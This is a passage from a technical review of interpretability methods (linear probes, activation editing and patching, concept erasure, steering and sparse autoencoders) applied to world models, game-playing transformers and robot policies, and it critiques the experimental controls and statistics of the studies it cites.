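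Uncertainty also complicates probes for hidden objects. McMillen and Yilmaz tried to train their tracker to predict how blocks bounce by minimising its squared position error. When it could not distinguish blocks that would continue from blocks that would turn back, it learned to predict that the block would stop at the wall. This midpoint between the two outcomes has the lowest average error, although no block ever stops there. A probe trained on squared error will likewise output the average of the possible positions, so for uncertain objects it is better to train the probe to assign a probability to each position.

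A stronger poker test would keep the visible cards the same and change only the betting. A large raise should shift the belief about that opponent's hand towards strong hands, by an amount that depends on how the simulated players bet. Since Kamel and colleagues programmed those players, they could compute the correct shift and check whether the readout matches it.

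## Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads

A model causally uses a concept if editing how a hidden state encodes it changes the model's output in the way the environment's rules predict. Suppose a probe can read the ball's position from a hidden state in IRIS. If IRIS uses that information, editing the hidden state to encode a ball ten pixels further right should shift the ball the same distance in the predicted next frame. If the predicted frame doesn't change, the probe could still decode the position, but there is no evidence that later layers used it.

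A probe that decodes a variable very well can still be useless for editing it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) showed this in *Pretty Linear Liars*, using a small transformer that predicts the output of a random process with three hidden states. The best prediction depends on the belief about those states, and they could compute that belief exactly. They fitted linear probes for the belief, used each probe's weights to edit the transformer's representation of it, and checked whether the predictions changed to match.

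| Probe | Decoding error | Prediction error after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.000095 | 0.214 |
| Ridge penalty | 0.00399 | 0.00195 |

The probe without a penalty decoded the belief 42 times more accurately, but its edits were 110 times worse. The formula for its weights explains why. Along a principal direction where the hidden states have variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $c$ with the concept, the weight is

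$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty and $n$ the number of examples. With no penalty, a direction with almost no variance can get a huge weight from a tiny covariance. The probe then points mostly along directions in which the hidden state hardly varies, and edits along them barely affected the output. The same thing happened when Emneby and colleagues edited birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B. Edits with the unpenalised probe left the error at 13.7, the same as no edit, while the ridge probe cut it to 7.1. They chose each penalty by how well its edits worked and scored it on the same examples, so the ridge results may be slightly flattering. Still, a failed edit may be the fault of the probe and not a sign that the model ignores the concept.

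### Adding, patching and erasing

The simplest intervention adds the probe's direction to the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat w, \qquad \hat w = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

This raises the probe's readout by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$. If the readout is in pixels and $\lVert w \rVert = 0.5$, moving the encoded ball ten pixels to the right takes $\alpha = 20$.

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with the one from another run. Take two *Breakout* sequences that differ only in the ball's position, which is on the left in the "clean" run and on the right in the "corrupted" one. The researcher runs the corrupted sequence, swaps in one hidden state from the clean run, and records the probability of the code that draws the ball on the left. The recovery rate is

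$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

If that probability is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.70 after the patch, recovery is $(0.70 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 0.75$, meaning the patch restored three quarters of the difference. Recovery can go above 1 if the patch overshoots, or below 0 if it moves the output the wrong way. It is unreliable when the two runs give similar outputs. With probabilities of 0.52 and 0.50, an accidental change of 0.01 would count as 50% recovery.

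Patching a whole hidden state also copies everything else that differs between the runs. A narrower version swaps only the component along one unit direction $v$:

$$h' = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h)\, v$$

Emneby and colleagues edited birth years this way, giving one person's hidden state the value that another person's had along the probe's direction.

Erasing a concept tests whether the model needs it. For a single direction, the edit sets the component along $v$ to its average:

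$$h' = h - \big(v \cdot (h - \bar h)\big)\, v$$

Removing one direction often doesn't fully erase a concept, so iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeatedly fits a probe and removes its direction. LEACE, a later method, computes a single edit that prevents linear probes from recovering the concept. If the model still performs well after the erasure, it may not need the concept, or it may hold the information in a form that linear erasure misses.

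Beckmann and colleagues applied both erasing and adding to a network trained on routes through Manhattan, which has what they call a goal compass, a circular code for the direction of the destination. When they erased the compass, the network's moves stayed legal, but it became much worse at reaching distant destinations. General damage would probably have produced illegal moves as well, so the fact that the moves stayed legal is part of the evidence that the network uses the compass to navigate. When they set the compass to a direction of their choice, the route followed that direction over the next 12 moves, with a median deviation of 18.1°.

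### What a convincing test needs

The researcher should predict a specific change and then measure it in the model's output. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) instead measures the change with the probe itself. Alam trained a probe at layer 5 of the video encoder VideoMAE to separate possible from impossible events, then added the probe's direction to the hidden states. The probe's estimated probability that an event was impossible went to 1 or 0, depending on the sign of the added direction. But adding a probe's own weights to its input has to raise its score. Adding the direction at layers 6 to 11 had no effect, and Alam concludes that the relevant representation lies at layer 5 or earlier. Layers 6 to 11 run after layer 5, so edits there could not have reached the probe.

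*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) makes a better measurement, on the generated video itself. The researchers took random seeds for which a video generator shows a ball rolling left, and pushed the hidden states along a probe's direction for "right". This reversed the ball more often than asking for a ball rolling right in the prompt. As a control, they pushed towards "left", which reversed none of the balls. That control is weak because a push towards "left" is unlikely to reverse a ball that is already rolling left, so it doesn't show what a push in an arbitrary direction would do.

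Comparing an edit with random directions of the same size tests whether its effect depends on the direction chosen. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares seven ways of choosing a direction meant to make language models' answers more accurate. The edits changed the answers, but none consistently improved accuracy. One direction came from an adapter whose reward had risen during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size.

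A random push may be too weak a control, since it can fall mostly along directions that don't affect the network's output. A stricter control sets a real feature to the wrong value. In one experiment, Beckmann and colleagues shifted the taxi's encoded position to an intersection beside its destination and checked whether the next move reached the destination. The edit worked in at least one suitable scene for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. This standard is lenient, because an intersection counts even if the edit failed in every other scene. Encoding a random intersection instead would show how often the network outputs the same move anyway.

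An edit should also change its target without broadly corrupting the rest of the state, a criterion set out in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026). In *Breakout*, for example, moving the ball should leave the bricks, the score and the paddle unchanged.

Finally, the edited hidden state should resemble those that occur in ordinary runs. A large enough edit gives later layers an input unlike anything from training, so their response reveals little about how the model normally works. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) makes it an experimental question whether a successful edit recreates a hidden state that the model naturally uses. A basic check is whether the edited component stays within its range in recorded play. Swapping in a value from a real frame guarantees this, but the component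 may still combine with the rest of the state in an abnormal way, such as placing a ball inside a wall.

### Othello-GPT plays on the edited board

The board edits in Othello-GPT are among the clearest evidence that a network uses what a probe reads. Li and colleagues gave the network part of a game, chose one disc, and changed the hidden state until their neural-network probe read the disc as the other colour. Each step of the edit was

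$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal L(p(h), B')}{\partial h}$$

where $p(h)$ is the board that the probe reads, $B'$ is the board the researchers want, and $\mathcal L$ measures the difference. Nanda and colleagues replaced this search with a single addition, using their linear probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty".

Both teams scored the edits the same way. For an edited board with $N$ legal moves, they took the network's top $N$ predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out.

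| Edit | Method | Errors with no edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable board | Gradient search | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a square, unreachable board | Gradient search | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc | Adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | Adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edit in the second half of a game | Adding a direction | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Every illegal prediction takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors per edited board therefore means at most 6% of those boards led to any mistake.

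This score tests both that an edit makes the right change and that it changes little else, because disturbing an unrelated move counts as an error. The gradient search used only the probe's reading of the board, so it had no information about which moves would become legal, and the network had to compute them itself. Both teams compared their edits with no edit, not with random pushes of the same size. A random control would have been easy to add, but it is hard to see how random pushes could produce nearly the exact list of legal moves for a chosen board a thousand times.

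The unreachable boards are a deliberate exception to the rule about normal hidden states. No sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the network can't have memorised what follows them. Its success on these boards suggests that it applies something like the rules to whatever board it encodes.

The edits had to cover several layers. Li and colleagues got their best results by editing five consecutive layers. In one example, the probe read the original colour again one layer after the first edit, and the new colour held only after further edits. Nanda and colleagues also found that editing too few layers left the predictions unchanged. They suggest that later layers may still use what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, or that the network compensates for the change. A failed edit at a single layer is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a concept.

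When editing the last layers to flip a disc changes the model's predicted moves, at least part of the effect has to come from layers that combine the edit with the rest of the board, rather than from the added vector changing the output directly. A fixed vector added just before the output changes each move's score by about the same amount on every board, but the moves that a flipped disc makes legal depend on the discs around it.

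Li and colleagues then used the edits to measure how much each square mattered to a predicted move. They edited the squares one at a time and recorded how much the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if that network also predicts which moves are good.

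Researchers can also use edits to compare models. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) describes transformers that solve a Rubik's Cube, some of them trained explicitly to model the cube's state. In 36,440 cases, the researchers changed the encoded cube state and checked whether the model's next move suited the new state. Edits succeeded more often in the models with explicit state training, and the researchers infer that those models rely more on their cube representation. The probes also read the cube more accurately in those models, so more accurate edits could explain part of the difference.

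### One board for several games

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained each transformer on a mixture of two games to find out whether it would represent each game's board separately. In one variant, NoMidFlip, players flip only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In another, DelFlank, players remove trapped discs from the board and may move next to any of their own discs.

One study trained separate probes for standard Othello and for a variant, then used the Othello probes to edit the network's representation of the board during games of the variant. These edits were nearly as effective as edits with the variant's own probes, and both did far better than no edit. The network therefore appears to use the same board representation for both games.

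The result is less surprising for NoMidFlip, where the two sets of directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, than for DelFlank, where it was about 0.67. A push along an Othello direction still moves the hidden state about 67% as far along the matching DelFlank direction as a direct push of the same size, which may be enough if the push is strong. Repeating the test at several strengths would show whether it takes a stronger push to make the same edit with the Othello probes.

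If the board is shared, something else must determine which game's rules the network applies. Many openings are legal in both standard Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. Chawla and his co-authors traced the choice of rules to a path through the layer-4 MLP, one attention head in layer 5, and the layer-5 MLP. They then steered these components on new openings legal in both games and measured how the network divided probability among moves legal in only one of the games. Standard Othello's share was 0.48 without steering, 0.68 when they steered towards Othello, and 0.01 when they steered towards NoMidFlip.

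As a control, they steered the second most influential head in layer 5 along a direction learned for that head in the same way, and the share stayed at its baseline. This is a stricter control than a random vector because it uses a learned direction in a similar component. Disabling the path also had a narrow effect. The total probability on legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964, while the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.0001 to 0.0115. The team trained each network once, so the choice might happen elsewhere in a network from another training run.

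### What Zhang's push on IRIS shows

Zhang tried to show that IRIS, a token world model, causally uses what a probe reads. Zhang added the probe's direction to the model's hidden states at layer 5 in *Breakout*, in varying amounts $\alpha$, and measured how much the predicted codes changed. The measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The correlation between the size of $\alpha$ and the KL divergence was 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

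The correlation doesn't support that conclusion, because a push in almost any direction would produce it. With no push, the divergence is zero, which is its minimum. Near a minimum, a smooth function grows with the square of the distance:

$$\text{KL} \approx k\alpha^2$$

Here $k$ is larger for directions that affect the output more, but the correlation doesn't depend on $k$. For pushes spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is $\sqrt{15/16} \approx 0.97$. We would therefore expect Zhang's figure from any direction that affects the output, even one unrelated to the ball.

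Zhang reports no random-direction control for the push. The study's controls apply only to the probes.

The sizes of the effects are more informative than the correlation, and they are small. At $\alpha = 40$, the KL divergence was 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle. A standard bound, Pinsker's inequality, limits how much probability can have moved between codes:

$$\text{probability moved} \le \sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$$

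This gives at most 3% for the ball and 13% for the paddle. If the ball occupies only one of the 16 codes and Zhang averaged over all of them, the change at that code could have been larger, but no more than about 13%. An edit that moved the ball elsewhere on the screen should make the old code unlikely and a new one likely.

The probe may partly explain this result, because its ridge penalty of 1 was weak for thousands of frames and could have left its weights pointing along directions that IRIS hardly uses. Zhang takes the 16-fold difference between the paddle and the ball as a sign that the model relies more on the paddle. But a push of 40 may correspond to a different number of pixels for each, and the paddle may affect more codes.

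A better experiment would choose $\alpha$ so that the probe's readout moves by a set distance, such as ten pixels, and decode the predicted frame. A detector would then measure how far the ball moved and whether the paddle, bricks or score changed. Repeating the edit with a few hundred random directions, and with the paddle's direction, would show how often edits in other directions move the ball as far. IRIS could well use the ball position that the probe reads, since its *Breakout* rollouts are fairly accurate, but the existing experiment is only weak evidence of this.

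### Attention heads and missing tokens in IRIS

Zhang also looked at where IRIS's 40 attention heads attend. Four heads concentrate on different regions of the 4×4 grid of codes, and Zhang suggests that they divide up the tracking of objects. But a head that always attends to the same region isn't tracking anything that moves. To show that a head tracks the ball, one would need evidence that its attention follows the ball from frame to frame and that disabling it damages predictions about the ball in particular.

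Zhang measured how focused the heads are by their entropy, which ranged from 1.0 to 1.75 nats, against a maximum of 2.83 for attention spread evenly over 17 tokens. This exaggerates the focus if the figures are averages over all positions. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, the second to two tokens, and so on. Perfectly even attention would then average

$$\frac{1}{17}\sum_{k=1}^{17} \ln k \approx 1.97$$

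so a head at 1.75 would be close to having no preference.

The ablation experiment is closer to a causal test. Zhang replaced the token for each of the 16 codes in turn with zeros, an average token or a random codebook entry, and measured how much the predictions changed. The tokens' order of importance was nearly the same for all three replacements, with rank correlations above 0.92. The most important was token 0, in the corner that shows the score and some of the bricks. Replacing it changed about half of the predicted codes.

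The agreement shows that the ranking doesn't depend much on the replacement, but not that token 0 matters because of what it depicts. Token 0 comes first in the frame, so every later position can attend to it, and transformers often treat the first token of a sequence specially whatever it contains. Zhang writes in the abstract that tokens containing objects are disproportionately important, but the correlation between a token's importance and its distance from the ball was about 0.56 in *Breakout* and 0.13 in *Pong*. Taken literally, these positive correlations mean that tokens farther from the ball mattered more.

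Comparing frames would separate the effect of a token's content from the effect of its position. If replacing token 9 does more damage when the ball is in that token's part of the screen than when that part is empty, the difference must come from what the token depicts.

### Background regions and robot actions

A world action model predicts future frames and the robot's actions together, and these two predictions could depend on different parts of its hidden state. In *Making Foresight Actionable*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) found cases where the model predicted video of a humanoid robot doing the right thing but predicted the wrong action.

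One experiment tested which parts of the scene affected the action by replacing the video model's hidden state at one image location at a time and measuring how far the predicted action moved. In one example, the location with the largest effect was a person standing in the background. When the replacement was zeros, the whole background had a large effect.

Each heatmap is rescaled so that its most influential location is always brightest, so these striking examples don't show how large the effects are. The team also disturbed the region where the hand meets the object and a sample of background locations, and the table shows how many times more the action changed for the hand region. Their remedy, AGRA, trains the video model's features to resemble those of the image encoder DINOv2.

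| Replacement | Original model | With AGRA |
|---|---|---|
| Average hidden state | 8.41 | 10.31 |
| Hidden states from outside the region | 8.36 | 10.19 |
| Zeros | 1.95 | 2.82 |
| Shuffled hidden states | 0.99 | 1.01 |

By the first two measures, the original model depended about eight times more on the hand region than on the background. The action also depended on irrelevant parts of the image, but the bystander example isn't typical. The much lower ratio for zeros shows why hidden states should stay in the normal range. A vector of zeros may be so unusual that it disrupts the action wherever it appears, which would make the background look more important than it is.

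AGRA raised the robot's success rate on familiar tasks from 34% to 80%. Qiu and colleagues credit the stronger focus on the hand region, but this may explain only part of the gain. The ratios rose by only about a fifth for the two more natural replacements, and copying DINOv2's features probably changed much else.

### Steering robots with feedback

In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) edited hidden states to help simulated robots cope with a tilted camera, a displaced gripper or a noisy image. They ran each model on pairs of inputs, one with the disturbance and one without, and averaged the differences between the hidden states. Adding this average, at a fixed strength, to the hidden state from a disturbed input moves it towards the state from an undisturbed one.

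A fixed push takes no account of how far the hidden state already is from its target, so it can overshoot. Their method, WA-LQR, corrects for this with feedback. It first compresses the hidden state to a short vector $z$. If $v$ is the direction of the average difference and $\beta^*$ the desired strength along it, the push is

$$u = K\,(\beta^* - v \cdot z)\, v$$

which shrinks to zero as the hidden state reaches the target. The matrix $K$ comes from a standard method in control theory, the linear quadratic regulator. It approximates each layer as a linear function and finds the pushes that minimise a weighted sum of squared distances from the target and squared push sizes.

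The table gives average success rates over three to five tasks.

| Model and disturbance | No steering | Fixed push | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy, noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT, gripper | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT, noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA, camera | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
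| LingBot-VA, gripper | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA, noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

The gains against image noise in the first two models are far too large to be due to chance. With feedback, Cosmos-Policy gained 11 to 13 points, a little over twice the standard error, so the gains are probably real but their size is uncertain. Feedback made no clear difference in LingBot-VA, and the fixed push made that model much worse on noisy images.

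Hong and colleagues had expected LingBot-VA to respond poorly to steering, because a linear classifier using only three dimensions could barely separate its disturbed hidden states from its undisturbed ones. The same kind of classifier could separate them in the other two models. Across models and tasks, clearer separation went with larger gains from steering, so in this case readability does help predict whether an edit will work. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LingBot-VA, because the team reused task groupings from Cosmos-Policy.

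The main comparisons don't include pushes in random directions. A random push is very unlikely to raise success from 27% to 67%, but testing some would help check the smaller gains. Success is also a broad measure, since a robot can succeed for many reasons. The noise results show that the part of the hidden state disturbed by noise affects the robot's actions, but not that the model uses a particular concept, such as the position of a cup. To show that, an experimenter would have to change the cup's encoded position and check that the arm reaches for the new place.

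Even the sign of a direction can be uncertain. *RoboIRS* (2026) chooses where to intervene in a robot policy using a classifier that separates successful attempts from failed ones. It runs trials to choose whether to add or subtract the direction, because a direction that separates success from failure need not cause success. This is sensible as long as the final score comes from new trials. If neither sign has any effect and the true success rate is 50%, the better result from two 30-trial tests will still be about five percentage points too high on average.

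## Finding features without labels

A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought to label. If a researcher trains probes for the ball, the paddle and the score in *Breakout*, those probes can't reveal anything else the network tracks, such as a gap in the wall that the ball could slip through. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large set of directions from the hidden states alone, and the researcher then tries to work out what each one represents.

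Superposition is the idea that motivates SAEs. A network whose hidden state has 512 numbers may need to represent thousands of concepts. If only a few concepts matter at any moment, the network can give each one a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. Single neurons then respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

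An SAE is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a list of feature activations $f$, and the decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them:

$$f = g\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat h = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

As before, $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is active. The list of features, called the dictionary, is usually longer than the hidden state. For Othello-GPT's 512 numbers, researchers have used 4,096 or 8,192 features. A common training objective is

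$$\mathcal L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second pushes most activations to zero. The directions have length 1 because otherwise training could reduce the second term by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

The penalty also distorts the features that remain. Suppose a single concept adds a vector of length $a$ along $d_i$. Minimising $(a - f_i)^2 + \lambda f_i$ gives

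$$f_i = \max(0,\; a - \lambda/2)$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, an SAE shrinks a contribution of length 1 to 0.8 and one of length 0.15 to 0. A small ball may add very little to a hidden state that also encodes the scenery, so the SAE could miss it even if the world model depends on it.

Several designs reduce this shrinkage. A gated SAE computes which features are active separately from how strong they are. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. A third method, p-annealing, replaces $f_i$ in the penalty with $f_i^p$ and lowers $p$ during training, so the penalty for a strong activation becomes only slightly larger than for a weak one.

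### Naming and checking a feature

To name a feature, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common, an approach that *Llama Scope* (2024) calls the encoder view. These inputs can mislead, because a feature whose top 20 boards all have a knight on f3 may also activate weakly on thousands of boards that don't. A better test is to turn the guess into a classifier, "the feature is active if and only if there is a knight on f3", and measure its precision and recall on new games. This test needs labels, but only after training, and only for concepts that researchers identified from the features.

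The dictionary as a whole also needs checking, so researchers run the model with $\hat h$ in place of $h$ and measure how much of its predictive accuracy remains, compared with replacing $h$ by zeros. Finally, they can change one feature and see whether the output changes as the feature's name implies, with the controls that any intervention needs.

### Scoring dictionaries on board games

Board games, unlike ordinary text, come with a known list of features that an SAE should find, because the rules determine what is on every square. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) used such lists to score more than 500 SAEs for each of two models, one trained on Othello transcripts and the other on chess transcripts.

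Their first metric, coverage, tests whether single features match single facts. For each fact $c$ in a set $\mathcal C$, such as "there is a white knight on f3", it finds the feature that classifies the fact best and averages the scores:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal C|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal C} \max_i F_1(f_i, c)$$

The other metric, board reconstruction, uses the features together. On 1,000 games, the researchers noted every fact that a feature indicated with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000, they rebuilt each board from the facts attached to whichever features were active. These were the best results:

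| Game and metric | Linear probe | SAE on the trained model | SAE on an untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess, board reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello, board reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Coverage can be low while reconstruction is high if features respond to arrangements of pieces. Suppose a feature is active only when a knight stands on f3 and the king has castled. Its precision for "knight on f3" is perfect, but its recall may be only 30%, which gives an F1 of $2 \times 0.3 / 1.3 = 0.46$. A dozen such features could together identify nearly every board with a knight on f3, even though no single feature represents that property alone.

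The metrics also showed that dictionaries with 8,192 features described the board better than those with 4,096, even though they did no better on the usual measures, reconstruction error and sparsity.

The SAE's 2024 Othello coverage score of 0.52 may be too low. Cao and colleagues, who used the same scoring software in November 2026, point out that it divides by 192 facts, although the 64 facts about empty squares can't count towards the score. That caps coverage at 0.667. If the cap also applied in 2024, the SAE's corrected score would be 0.78. The linear probe's 0.99 is above the cap, so the cap can't have applied to it, and the two scores may not be on the same scale.

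Work since 2024 has shown that the choice of SAE matters a great deal. Cao and colleagues compared eight types on Othello-GPT at roughly equal sparsity, and board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. The SAEs used about 219 active features per hidden state, which is not very sparse for a vector of 512 numbers.

They then tried to detect illegal moves without examples of illegal moves. Their detector measures how much the hidden state changes from one move to the next, and flags a move if the changes after it become unusually small. It ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time using hidden states, and about 75% of the time using the features of a gated SAE, the best of the eight. A linear probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves reached 94% on its own test games.

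### Probes against SAE features in chess

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer model on transcripts of 94 million online chess games, then a gated sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 12,288 features for each layer. Linear probes on the hidden states predicted the board state far better than linear probes on the SAE features. The best SAE probe only matched the hidden-state probe at layer 3, and at most layers the SAE probes did worse than a probe on the model's input embeddings.

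Davis and colleagues suggest that the main trouble isn't lost information but features that mix unrelated chess concepts. This doesn't explain the reading scores well. The decoder is linear, so any weighted sum of the reconstructed hidden state is also a weighted sum of the features:

$$w \cdot \hat h = w \cdot b_d + \sum_i (w \cdot d_i)\, f_i$$

A probe on the features can therefore do at least as well as a probe on the reconstruction, no matter how the features divide up the board. Either the reconstruction had lost much of the information about the board, or the probes on the features, which had 16 times as many inputs, hadn't trained well.

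The editing test was meant to erase from the hidden state the piece on the square that the model rated as its most likely next token. After edits with linear probes, the model gave an average total probability of 88.8% to moves that were legal without that piece. These edits left the model's top prediction unchanged only 0.05% of the time, compared with 98.75% for a random vector of the same length.

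The SAE edits were only slightly better than no edit. The abstract gives their success rate as 41%, but the model scored 41.0% without any edit because it usually assigns some probability to moves by other pieces.

This result counts against a particular way of using SAEs. Neither kind of edit switched a single feature on or off. One decoded the weights of a probe trained on all the features, and the other subtracted the average features of boards without the piece from those of boards with it. Once decoded, that difference is simply

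$$\mathbb E[\hat h \mid \text{piece}] - \mathbb E[\hat h \mid \text{no piece}]$$

If the SAE reconstructed hidden states well, this would nearly equal the same difference computed without an SAE. The study didn't test that simpler edit, so the averages may have failed for reasons unrelated to the SAE.

The ordinary probes worked for a harder edit in one example. Davis and colleagues edited four squares at once to swap two black pawns between files, so that White's pawn on e4 could no longer capture. Before the edit, the model gave that capture a probability of 75.8%. Afterward, it gave moves by the e4 pawn almost no probability, and the pawn on d2 became the most likely to move.

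Defenders of SAEs can accept all of this. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Kenny Peng and colleagues titled *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. The contents of a chess square are a known concept, so probes ought to do better there. But this defence also means that high scores on board-game metrics aren't evidence of discovery, because they measure how well an SAE recovers a list of concepts that researchers already had. Supporting the claim would require an SAE to find a concept that nobody was looking for.

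### An unexpected code in maze-solving transformers

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards et al., 2024) examines two six-layer transformers that receive a maze as text and write out the path. The text lists every pair of connected cells, with a semicolon after each pair, followed by the start and the target. The networks differ mainly in how they encode a token's position. Stan learned a separate vector for each position, while Terry uses rotary encoding. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry solved 94.3%.

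Both networks resemble the transcript models, and neither is a simulator. Their input gives the maze layout explicitly, though, so they have to organise it rather than infer it.

The researchers looked for the layout in two ways, starting with attention. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attend from each semicolon to the two cells just before it, which gathers the information about a connection into one hidden state. Stan's three heads divide the cells like the squares of a chessboard, with one attending mostly to the "black" cells and the other two mostly to the "white" ones.

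Then they trained SAEs on the hidden states after the first layer and used decision trees to find which features predicted each connection. Terry had one feature per connection. Surprisingly, Stan had two, one specific to the connection and a general one that appeared with all of them. This may explain why earlier attempts to edit such models with linear probes failed, because a single direction fitted to "these cells are connected" would also disturb the general feature.

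The two analyses agreed. From the attention heads' weights, the researchers calculated the vector that Stan should write for each connection, and these vectors closely matched the SAE's directions once they accounted for the general feature. Disabling a head's contribution also weakened the matching features, with the same chessboard pattern. Because an SAE does not use any information about attention heads, this agreement is better evidence than either method gives alone. The pattern was less clear in Terry.

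The SAE supplied the unexpected structure, but recognising it still required labels, because the decision trees had to be given the connections in each maze.

Spies and colleagues then edited the features. To add a connection, they set its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had observed, and to remove one, they set its feature to zero. They counted an edit as successful if the network then drew the right path for the edited maze. Adding worked better than removing, and they suggest that the networks rely more on the presence of connections than on their absence.

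But the two edits weren't equally strong. Adding a feature put it at full strength at every semicolon in the list, while removing one changed little except at the one semicolon where it had been active. The names of both cells also stayed in the input, where later layers could still use them. Adding the feature at a single semicolon would be a fairer comparison.

In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases and removing one never did. The removals failed because those tests started from a maze with an extra connection, which made the input longer than any Stan had trained on. The additions gave Stan the same number of connections without the longer input, and their partial success shows that its path-finding could handle more connections than its position encoding allowed it to read.

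### Robot policies

Much of the recent work with SAEs is on vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are robot policies such as OpenVLA. Their training does not require them to predict the next frame, so a feature that activates just before a grasp may represent what the robot is about to do rather than what will happen to the object.

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found features for basic motions and for the meaning of objects and instructions, and others that responded only to particular training episodes. Fine-tuning on small datasets increased this memorisation. The memorised features are a good argument for unsupervised methods, because a researcher probing for a list of physical variables would be unlikely to test for individual episodes. The team also changed the robots' behaviour by steering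 features. According to *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers*, a later paper discussed below, the team's main experiments first averaged all of a model's tokens into one vector, which discards information about where things are in the image.

Features are harder to name in robot models than in language models because their meaning can't be read from words. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) propose a partly automatic method in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. Software finds moments when the path of the robot's hand changes, then groups similar moments from different attempts into events, such as approaching or releasing an object. Each feature gets a score for how sharply its activity spikes, rises or falls at those events. The events don't depend on the sparse autoencoder, because they come only from the hand's movement and the recordings. However, they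 miss anything that doesn't change the hand's path, such as an object slipping.

Before editing anything, Jin and colleagues replaced hidden states with their sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions and measured how often the robot completed its tasks. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68% to 34.8% at the best layer and to zero at layer 16, even though the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance there. Another policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, stayed above 95% at every layer they tested.

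They blame OpenVLA's output format, which divides each dimension of movement into 256 bins, so small errors can select the wrong bin and then build up. The SAE may also lose a low-variance signal that decides how the robot moves. Only about 1,000 of the 32,768 features at layer 16 were ever active, which suggests that a few directions account for nearly all the variance. An SAE can reproduce those directions and still lose the signal, just as a low-variance variable in LeWorldModel can be readable but barely affect distances.

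To keep this error out of their edits, Jin and colleagues added only the difference between two reconstructions:

$$h' = h + \hat h(f') - \hat h(f)$$

Here $f'$ is the edited list of features. The edit leaves unchanged whatever the SAE fails to capture. In OpenVLA, changing features that scored highly for events reduced success more than changing features chosen by average activity or at random. In $\pi_{0.5}$, single-feature edits to the vision-language part had little effect, while editing almost any choice of high-scoring features in the part that produces actions made success collapse. A fall in success shows that a feature matters to the policy, but not what the feature means, because many kinds of damage make a robot fail. A stronger test of whether a feature means "release" would be to activate it early and see whether the gripper opens.

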